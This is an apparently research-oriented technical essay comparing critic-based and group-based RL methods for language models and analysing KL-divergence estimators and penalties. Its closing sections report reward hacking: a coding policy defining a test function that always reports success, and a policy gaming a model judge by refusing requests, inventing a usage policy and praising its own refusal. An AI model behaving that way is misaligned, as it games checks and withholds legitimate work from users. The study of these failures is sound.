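With policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, VinePPO outperformed PPO, RLOO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Its training iterations were generally slower, but it needed fewer of them and matched the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Credit for individual steps was therefore useful, even though the critics of the time didn't provide it. Those critics lacked most of the fixes that researchers have since developed. VinePPO also needs more computation as responses get longer. With eight continuations per step, a 20-step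 response needs 160. For a coding agent, the files and running programs have to return to their earlier state along with the text.

### A critic that values only the prompt

Between a group and an ordinary critic there is a third option, which is to train a critic but ask it only how likely the policy is to solve the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, do this with one response per prompt. If the predicted chance of success is $V(x)$, every token gets the advantage

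$$A=R-V(x).$$

The critic learns to predict the final outcome from the prompt, using binary cross-entropy loss. If it predicts a value of 0.6 for a prompt, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.4.

Wang and colleagues were responding to a fault in ordinary critics, which in their experiments could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions only near the end. They also object that advantages vanish late in a correct response. This objection is weaker, because the last tokens should receive almost no credit if the solution is already secure. The critic's real failure is not crediting the earlier steps that made it secure.

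The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 1 | 44.1 | 56.4 |
| GRPO | 8 | 47.1 | 57.4 |
| SPPO | 1 | 48.1 | 58.1 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | 1 | – | 58.6 |

SPPO's lead over GRPO is about one point, too little to settle which is better. The comparison with PPO is more informative, since SPPO did better with a critic that estimates only a problem's difficulty, not the value of each partial solution. Switching PPO to SPPO's value loss, with no other change, did not help, and Wang and colleagues stopped those runs after 500 steps because their scores were falling. A small critic was also enough for the larger policy, which makes sense if difficulty is easier to judge than a half-finished solution.

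The SPPO paper reports that SPPO matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times faster. Some of that speed-up may come from updating the policy more often on smaller batches. A group method can do the same by using fewer prompts per batch, so the speed-up doesn't measure the benefit of the critic alone.

### When an attempt takes hundreds of turns

One problem with using groups for agent tasks is that attempts can take very different amounts of time. If seven attempts at a task finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, GRPO can't compute any of the eight advantages until the last attempt ends. In a system that generates and trains at the same time, the policy has changed by then, so the first seven attempts are out of date.

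The other problem comes from the harness, the software that runs the agent, gives it tools and manages its context. When the text grows too long, many harnesses replace the history with a summary, which splits the attempt into pieces that start from different texts. Suppose a successful attempt with reward 1 is split into five pieces, and a failed attempt with reward 0 stays in one piece. Averaging over pieces gives a baseline of 0.83, so each successful piece gets an advantage of 0.17 and the failed one gets −0.83. Averaging over attempts gives a baseline of 0.5 and advantages of 0.5 and −0.5.

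Averaging over attempts removes that distortion, but the baseline can still be far off for the later pieces. A piece that starts after the agent has found the bug may succeed 90% of the time. A critic can predict 0.9 from the summary at the start of that piece.

These difficulties contributed to a change of method at Zhipu AI (Z.ai). According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the company trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, because it divided long attempts into pieces that it could not easily average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, SAO, and reports that it was part of the training pipeline for GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind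 GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

SAO makes one attempt per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is complete. Like GLM-5, it ignores tokens whose probability ratio lies outside a set interval. It updates the critic twice for each policy update and keeps the critic's attention layers frozen. When the agent calls a tool, the advantage calculation skips the tool's output and links the last token of the call to the first token the agent writes afterwards.

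The controlled experiments used a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each batch contained 128 attempts, which SAO spread over 128 prompts and GRPO over 16. On mathematics with a Python tool, accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
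| SAO, critic updated once per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, all critic weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| SAO, running average instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps and trailed SAO by 13.1 points on AIME 2025. Adding only the clipping rule to GRPO closed 9.3 points of that gap. The remaining 3.8 points equal about one problem out of 30, and SAO's lead on BeyondAIME is similar. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO solved 29.8% of tasks and GRPO with the same clipping solved 27.0%. These differences all favour the critic, but they are much smaller than a comparison with plain GRPO suggests, and they appeared only after roughly 400 steps of training.

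The variants in the table show that SAO's results depend heavily on how the critic is trained. SAO scored below the improved GRPO on AIME 2025 when all of the critic's weights were trainable, and on BeyondAIME when the critic was updated only once per batch. The last row shows that training on a single attempt per prompt requires a good baseline, whether or not it comes from a critic. This variant used the average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards as its baseline and barely improved on the starting model.

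Hou and colleagues also simulated a setting where each prompt gets only one piece of feedback, so groups are impossible, and where preferences change over time. Users of a deployed assistant similarly give feedback on the one answer they received, and can't be expected to judge seven more. In the simulation, a language model rewarded one writing style, then another, then a third. The critic adjusted to each change faster than a running average of the last 128 rewards, which still included scores from the previous style.

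### The same budget with and without a critic

Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test of whether long attempts require a critic in *ClawGym II*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B through two harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code, on tasks involving files, documents and software. In each update, the model made one attempt at each of 256 tasks under PPO and eight attempts at each of 32 tasks under GRPO, so both methods learned from 256 attempts.

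These harnesses also cut attempts into pieces. For GRPO, Song and colleagues computed one advantage per attempt and gave it to all of that attempt's pieces. They counted text shared by several pieces only once, so a heavily divided attempt didn't gain extra weight. PPO and GRPO both trained stably for 200 to 400 steps and finished with broadly comparable results, though PPO's entropy changed more smoothly.

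Whole attempts at the same task remain comparable even when they are divided into pieces, so their average is a legitimate baseline for every token in them, though an imprecise one for later pieces. The argument that divided attempts leave no fair group is therefore too strong. In this experiment, the extra precision of a critic brought no clear gain, even though PPO also had a separate stage of value pretraining that wasn't counted in the equal budgets. The PPO variant used $\lambda=1$ and treated the pieces as independent, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from a more elaborate critic.

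The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent, argues for PPO on similar grounds. It says that divided attempts are hard to group, that a critic can credit individual turns, and that a critic can use information the policy lacks. These are design arguments, and the report does not compare PPO directly with GRPO. The critic's extra information also needs a limit, which the team does not apply. The critic may see later turns, test results and even the final reward, all of which depend on the policy's choices and can therefore bias the gradient. Rewards rose steadily during training, but that doesn't show the extra information helped.

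When training collapsed, the team first blamed the algorithm, then found that about 16% of attempts contained an error caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. Repairs brought the rate below 2% and made collapses roughly ten times rarer. In any of these comparisons, a method that seems unstable on agent tasks may just be receiving wrong rewards.

### Where critics clearly win, and where they lose

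The largest advantage for a critic comes from a video game. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images as input to play Super Mario Land for more than 100 turns. The reward at each turn was the distance Mario had moved forward. In a test on one difficult stretch of the first level, PPO, which uses a critic, improved far more and more steadily than GRPO and Reinforce++, which do not. Of the variants without a critic, only GRPO with a single reward for the whole attempt improved noticeably.

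The critic was a small image network that took the screen as input and made one prediction per turn, so it needed little compute compared with a second language model. The game also made its task easier. Rewards were frequent, so the critic didn't have to learn everything from a distant outcome, and a single frame shows most of what matters. A half-finished software repair has neither advantage. Hou and colleagues, using one reward at the end, found that predicting a value for each turn worked worse than predicting one for each token. After 400 steps, the best per-turn version scored 62.8% on BeyondAIME and the per-token version scored 66.8%.

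Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, obtained the opposite result from Shi and colleagues. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three text-based tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 10.9 | 51.5 |
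| RLOO | 69.7 | 18.4 | 52.1 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 21.1 | 56.8 |

A test like VinePPO's traced the problem to the critic. It sampled several actions from the same point in an attempt, continued from each action several times, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as the measured results. The critic's ranking often matched near the end of the task but was close to random far from the end.

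Their remedy, SCALE, adds a second head to the critic that predicts only whether the task will succeed. SCALE gives an action extra credit based on the change in this prediction, and reduces that credit when the predictions are unreliable. It outperformed the other methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points. GiGPO, a group method, credits single actions without a critic by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same state. It reached 86.1% on the household tasks, far above PPO. The comparison works when attempts keep returning to identical states, which is more likely in a simulated kitchen than in a large code repository.

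### Which premises survive in which tasks

The arguments on both sides rest on premises that hold for some tasks and fail for others.

| Argument | Short tasks with a checkable answer | Long agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A group average is an accurate baseline | Holds for the prompt, and most of the response is close enough to it | Holds at the start, but late in an attempt the chance of success may be very different |
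| A group costs less than a critic | Holds, since repeated answers are cheap and all of them train the policy | The memory saving remains, but finished attempts wait for the slowest |
| A critic can credit single steps | Fails if the critic recognises success only near the end | The need is greatest here, but so is the difficulty of ranking early actions |
| A critic needs only one attempt | True, but of little use when the policy can easily try again | Decisive if the situation can't be repeated, otherwise mainly a gain in speed and variety of tasks |
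| Divided attempts have no fair group | The problem doesn't arise | Fails if the average is over whole attempts |

The case for an ordinary critic is weak for short mathematics problems. A group of sampled responses to the same prompt provides a good baseline, and SPPO suggests that a critic can match it by valuing the prompt alone. VinePPO is the main evidence that assigning credit to individual steps would help even on these problems, but it estimated that credit by sampling rather than with a critic.

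Long tasks don't necessarily require a critic. PPO and GRPO performed alike on ClawGym's long tasks, and PPO did worse on ALFWorld, where attempts usually take 10 to 20 turns. A critic is most clearly useful when the system can't wait for a group of attempts, when each situation occurs only once, or when frequent rewards make intermediate values easy to learn. Even then, the critic has to be good enough to help, and Hou and colleagues' variants show how easily the advantage disappears.

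### Using the value head to guide decoding

Developers normally discard the value head after training, but it could also help the finished model choose what to write. In the unfinished calculation "27 × 43 = 35² − 8² =" from earlier, the policy writes "1225" next 20% of the time. It succeeds 90% of the time after "1225" and 2.5% of the time after any other token, so ordinary sampling succeeds 20% of the time. If the program instead samples four candidates for the next token, "1225" is among them 59% of the time. Keeping the candidate with the highest value raises the success rate to 54% without changing the policy's weights.

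Game-playing systems have long combined policy and value outputs in this way. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite AlphaGo, which used a policy to propose moves and a value network to judge positions during tree search. *Don't Throw Away Your Value Model* (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the critic left over from PPO training. Its decoder builds a tree of possible continuations, using the policy's probabilities to decide which branches to explore and the value model to score unfinished text. The resulting text suited the training objective better than text sampled from the policy alone.

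Guided decoding needs a better value head than training at $\lambda=1$, where errors only add noise. Decoding uses the predictions directly to choose among candidates, and picking the highest score favours those the value head has overrated. An error that is the same for every candidate is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Poor ranking is the serious problem, and both Kazemnejad and colleagues and the SCALE experiments found it in ordinary PPO critics.

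Some critics that work well in training can't guide decoding. SPPO's critic gives the same value to every continuation of a prompt, and KAT-Coder's requires test results that don't exist until the agent has finished. A model trained with GRPO has no value head to reuse, so its developers would have to train one separately.

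## Measuring the distance to the teacher from samples

The KL penalty needs the divergence between policy and teacher over whole responses, which is impossible to compute exactly. The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{2350}$ responses of exactly 500 tokens. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the problem is hard in general even for some much simpler language models.

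Training software, such as Lambert's example code, instead adds up the log-ratios of the tokens in a response the policy has written. This sum is right on average, but for a single response it can be far off, or even negative.

### Three estimators from one ratio

Let $\rho$ be the teacher's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three ways to turn this ratio into an estimate:

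$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

In the three-token example, the starting distribution is the teacher and the policy has just been rewarded for the second token.

| Sampled token | Teacher | Policy | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.362 | 1.84 | −0.61 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.551 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
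| Third | 0.090 | 0.087 | 1.03 | −0.03 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average over the policy | | | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the true divergence of 0.22. The average of k2 is slightly too high, because k2 measures a different divergence that closely matches KL only when the two distributions are similar.

k3 is k1 plus the term $\rho-1$. The average of $\rho$ over the policy is the sum of the teacher's probabilities, which is 1, so the extra term averages zero. It also offsets the swings in k1, adding 0.84 to the estimate of −0.61 for the first token and taking 0.56 from the estimate of 0.81 for the second. Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Since $\log\rho$ is never larger than $\rho-1$, k3 is never negative. Getting the standard error down to a tenth of the true divergence takes about 890 sampled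 tokens with k1 and 10 with k3.

k3 improves on k1 most when the policy is close to the teacher. At a ratio of 0.99, k1 is 0.01 and k3 is 0.00005. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions at a divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the divergence for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At a divergence of 0.5, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. The bias of k2 rose from 0.2% at the smaller divergence to 25% at the larger one.

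k3 becomes noisier than k1 when the probability ratios are very large. Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, while the policy gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. The true divergence is 0.69. k3 is 0.19 for the common token and 493 for the rare one, so its standard deviation is 15.6, compared with 0.22 for k1. A batch without the rare token would give a k3 estimate of 0.19, less than a third of the true value.

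This problem gets worse if the software applies k3 to a whole response, because the token ratios multiply. If $\rho$ is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, the token-level k3 values add up to 0.47, but k3 for the whole response is about 13,800. Amini and colleagues measured the effect with a small GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The true divergence was about 6.76. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3, and k3 averaged only 6.28. They attribute the low average to numerical instability, though a finite sample that misses a few very large values would have the same effect.

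Language models normally avoid this by applying k3 to each token and adding the results. Diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right, lack such a simple split into tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) therefore uses k2, which has no exponential term. In a comparison of all three estimators on Sudoku, k2 gave stable training and the highest final reward.

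k3 also depends on the policy being able to sample every token that the teacher allows. If top-p sampling excludes the third token in the example, the teacher's probabilities for the other two add up to only 0.91. The term $\rho-1$ then averages −0.09, and k3 underestimates the divergence by that amount.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can subtract $\beta k$ from the reward, treating the estimate $k$ as a fixed number, or add $\beta k$ to the loss and let the software differentiate it. OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1 in the reward, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3 in the loss.

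The two placements give different gradients. The policy affects the average of $k$ in two ways, by changing the value of $k$ for each token and by changing how often it samples that token. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)].$$

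Putting $k$ in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Putting it in the reward produces only the second. An estimator with the right average can therefore give the wrong gradient, unless the missing term is zero.

For k1, the first term is zero. The teacher is frozen, so the gradient of $k_1=\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Its average over the policy's samples is zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

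When k1 is in the loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities. The penalty then adds noise without keeping the policy close to the teacher, and a larger $\beta$ only adds more noise. The penalty works as intended when k1 is in the reward, because its gradient is then exactly the second term.

For k3, the gradient is $(1-\rho)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Averaging it over the policy gives the gradient of the forward KL, from teacher to policy, instead of the reverse KL that developers usually intend. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call this restraint on the policy incidental, because it comes entirely from the control variate, $\rho-1$. Multiplying $\rho-1$ by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by $\lambda$.

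k2 has the opposite combination of properties. It is a biased estimate, but its gradient is $k_1\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is correct on average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, likewise connect k2 in the loss with k1 in the reward.

The next table gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the three scores in the example. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient.

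| Penalty | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss (correct) | −0.301 | 0.324 | −0.022 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.303 | 0.306 | −0.003 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.019 |

k3 in the loss is nearly correct here because the policy is still fairly close to the teacher. k3 in the reward provides almost no restraint. Its gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of the forward KL, and near the teacher these two almost cancel.

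The differences become serious when the policy is far from the teacher. When the policy has cut a token from 50% to 0.1%, the correct gradient on that token's score is −0.007. With k3 in the loss it is −0.499, a much stronger pull back towards the teacher. With k3 in the reward it is +0.492, which pushes the policy further away. When the policy does sample the rare token, k3 subtracts 493 times $\beta$ from its reward, so training makes the token rarer still. k1 is −6.2 for the same token, so subtracting $\beta$ times k1 increases the reward.

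### The effect of a token on later tokens

Each token in a response affects which prefixes come later. Suppose the policy and the teacher both give "However" and "Therefore" a probability of one half each. After "However", the policy's continuation is on average 3 nats from the teacher's, and after "Therefore" the two models agree. Making "However" less likely would reduce the divergence, but the log-ratio at that word is zero, so k2 in the loss contributes no gradient there.

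The full gradient multiplies each token's $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by the sum of the k1 values from that token to the end of the response. Putting k1 in the reward produces this sum, provided the return counts later penalties. A loss that handles each token separately omits the later k1 values, even if its gradient for the token itself is correct.

Tang and Munos tested how much these errors matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and compared the reward at equal divergence from the teacher. Using k1 in the loss gave the least reward. With $\beta=0.001$, using k3 in the loss gave similar results to using a correct gradient. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the teacher, where the two directions of KL are almost the same.

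They then used a 70-billion-parameter model as the teacher and trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to reduce the divergence. The gap between teacher and student was now much larger, and putting k3 in the loss did little to reduce it. A correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

### *A Comedy of Estimators*

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. They used leave-one-out baselines with five responses per prompt and values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. They tested the stable configurations on two other sets of math problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

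| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

These results fit the derivation. When training with k1 in the loss stayed stable, the model performed about as well as one trained without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise caused the unstable runs, and that bias and noise together caused the collapse with k3 in the reward.

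Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward did better on every test. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative lead was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient, and this also worked for k3 in a shorter experiment with Qwen. All three configurations with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss.

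The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because Shah and colleagues compared the methods at equal $\beta$. At the same $\beta$, k3 in the loss can pull much harder towards the teacher, and a smaller $\beta$ gave better results with both methods, so part of k1's advantage may come from a weaker pull. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing the methods at equal divergence, and found little difference, though only close to the teacher. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs, training without a penalty did best. The experiments give strong reasons to avoid k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward, but weaker evidence about how much k3 in the loss reduces accuracy.

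Shah and colleagues also studied asynchronous training, in which the sampler's weights lag behind the trainer's. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH at level 10. Training without a penalty was unstable. Using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it, but the other two configurations did not. k1 in the reward again scored higher on the final tests after training on MATH. None of the four gradients is exactly correct here, because the tokens come from an older policy.

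### Correcting for an older policy

Samples become outdated once the trainer makes more than one update from a batch, even without asynchronous sampling. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution being scored. On other tokens, the average is still nonnegative but does not estimate KL in either direction.

PPO and GRPO correct for sampling from the old policy by weighting the reward part of the objective by $w$, the ratio of current to old policy probability. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's KL term lacks this weight, and they correct it by replacing $k_3$ with $w\,k_3$.

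The weight also repairs the gradient. Since $\nabla_\theta w=w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta(w\,k_3)=w\,(k_3+1-\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=w\,k_1\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

Averaged over the old policy's tokens, this is the correct gradient of the reverse KL at each prefix. The correction matters even on the first update, when $w$ equals 1, because $w$ still has a gradient. Replacing $w$ with the constant 1 there would make the update follow the forward KL again.

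Zhang and colleagues' full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME problems. Besides correcting the KL term, it changes the clipping rule and periodically updates the reference model, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

DeepSeek used the same correction to train a released model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that the original k3 gradient becomes very large when the policy gives a sampled token much less probability than the teacher does. For the token cut from 50% to 0.1%, the multiplier on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is −499 with the original k3, but −6.2 times $w$ with the correction. DeepSeek reports that such noisy updates accumulate and make training unstable, and that the correction helps training converge. The model's training also included three other stabilising changes, so its success can't be attributed to this correction alone.

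The corrected loss still works one token at a time and leaves out each token's effect on later divergence. It also uses prefixes written by the old policy. Correcting for this would require multiplying the ratios of all the tokens in a response, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product is very noisy for long responses.

### Summing over the whole vocabulary

The policy and teacher heads compute a probability for every possible next token, not only the sampled one. The software can therefore calculate the divergence at each prefix exactly:

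$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)}.$$

In the three-token example, this gives 0.224 whichever token the policy samples. Summing this quantity over the positions in a sampled response gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence over whole responses. The estimate is still somewhat noisy because the policy's samples determine which prefixes the sum covers.

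Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate never has higher variance than k1. In their GPT-2 experiment with one response per prompt, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance. The remaining half therefore came from differences between prefixes, which no calculation at a single prefix can remove.

The exact divergence adds little arithmetic. The policy head already multiplies and adds thousands of numbers to score each token in the vocabulary, and the divergence needs only a few more operations per token. Memory is a bigger concern. For a response of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 49,152, one model's full set of log-probabilities takes 98 MB in 32-bit precision, compared with 2 kB for those of the sampled tokens alone. Processing a few positions at a time reduces peak memory, but the exact divergence can't be computed from stored log-probabilities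 of the sampled tokens, as k1 and k3 can.

Differentiating the exact sum gives the correct gradient at each prefix, because the sum covers every token rather than a sample. But it omits how earlier tokens affect which prefixes occur. Amini and colleagues add a term for that effect and show that the expected squared error of the complete estimate is no larger than that of the corresponding gradient based on k1.

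They compared the two gradients by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Over five runs with each gradient, rewards and divergences varied much less between runs with the full-vocabulary gradient. They then trained 18 models with each gradient at different values of $\beta$ and selected those that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. The full-vocabulary gradient produced 76% of the selected models, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models and the reviews are short, so the benefit for long reasoning tasks could be quite different.

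## What the teacher prevents and what it does not

The usual case for the KL penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it, is that a policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore keep the policy close to a reference model. The argument needs three premises:

1. The reward is accurate for text like the teacher's and less reliable elsewhere.
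2. The text that the teacher writes is acceptable.
3. A policy at a small divergence from the teacher writes similar text.

Each premise holds only in some settings. Developers also credit the penalty with preserving a model's other abilities and the variety of its answers. Those benefits don't follow from the three premises, so they need separate evidence.

### Over-optimising a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic measurement of how a reward model fails. Comparing a policy's score with its true quality throughout training would have taken too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those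 labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20 nats and is back at its starting level at 148 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

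The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train the policy directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the average true reward can rise by at most

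$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the useful divergence from 7.6 to 14.5 nats and the largest possible gain by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this form with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. They chose or reweighted sampled responses rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same gain, so a divergence budget in nats doesn't carry over from one method to the other.

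The evidence supports the premise that learned rewards become less accurate as the policy moves away from the teacher. The case is much weaker for verifiable rewards. A program that compares a final number with the known answer is as accurate on strange text as on familiar text, so a penalty restrains the policy without protecting the reward. Test suites fall in between, because a policy that writes code may find a way to interfere with the tests.

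### Tests of the penalty against reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the score without doing the task better. A strong enough penalty for diverging from the teacher must limit this, because it limits all change to the policy. It is more useful to test whether a penalised policy does the task better than an unpenalised one that has moved equally far from the teacher.

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. They liken the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

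A test with newer models supports this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its scores. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against the smaller judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five resulting policies showed similar reward hacking when the gold judge scored them. The test covers one policy model and one judge, and does not show what a stronger penalty would do.

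*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives an example of a stronger KL penalty removing most of the benefit of training. The model was trained on coding tasks where it could define its own test function that always reports success. Without regularisation, 49.8% of responses under the training system prompt combined this trick with a wrong solution. Increasing the KL weight suppressed the trick but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method suppressed the trick and kept the gain in accuracy.

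*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a link between the reward model's accuracy and flat regions, where small changes to the weights have little effect. It then steers training towards those regions. This also outperformed restraining the policy with a KL penalty, whether the rewards came from human preferences, rule-based checks of mathematics or a language model acting as judge.

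*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the reward itself. During training, a language model reads recent responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results.

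All the gold-judge experiments are weakened by using a model as the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues used a smaller judge that reasons before scoring, the policy earned high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note praising the refusal. The same trick scored about 90% with GPT-4.1 on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence that the policy's answers are good than a falling score is that the policy is hacking.

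### What the teacher already allows

The penalty on each response depends on how rare that response is under the teacher, and it grows slowly with rarity. It does not compare the policy with the teacher's typical behaviour. The premise that the teacher's text is acceptable is therefore less modest than it seems, even though developers normally start from a model that behaves well.

If the teacher does something with probability $q$, a policy that always does it has a divergence of $-\ln q$ nats from the teacher. For example, if the teacher flatters the user in 1% of its answers, a policy that flatters every user has a divergence of 4.6 nats. The penalty then subtracts 0.46 from the reward at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.005 at $\beta=0.001$. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy can always do what the teacher does once in 22,000 attempts. The penalty can therefore guarantee acceptable text only if the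 teacher's rare responses are also acceptable, including responses so rare that few developers could check them by sampling.

A divergence penalty also cannot distinguish a fault from an improvement. If the teacher gives the right proof and a manipulative answer equally rarely, the penalty for moving toward either is the same. Only the reward can separate them, and the penalty is used because the reward may be wrong.

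### Rare responses with extreme scores

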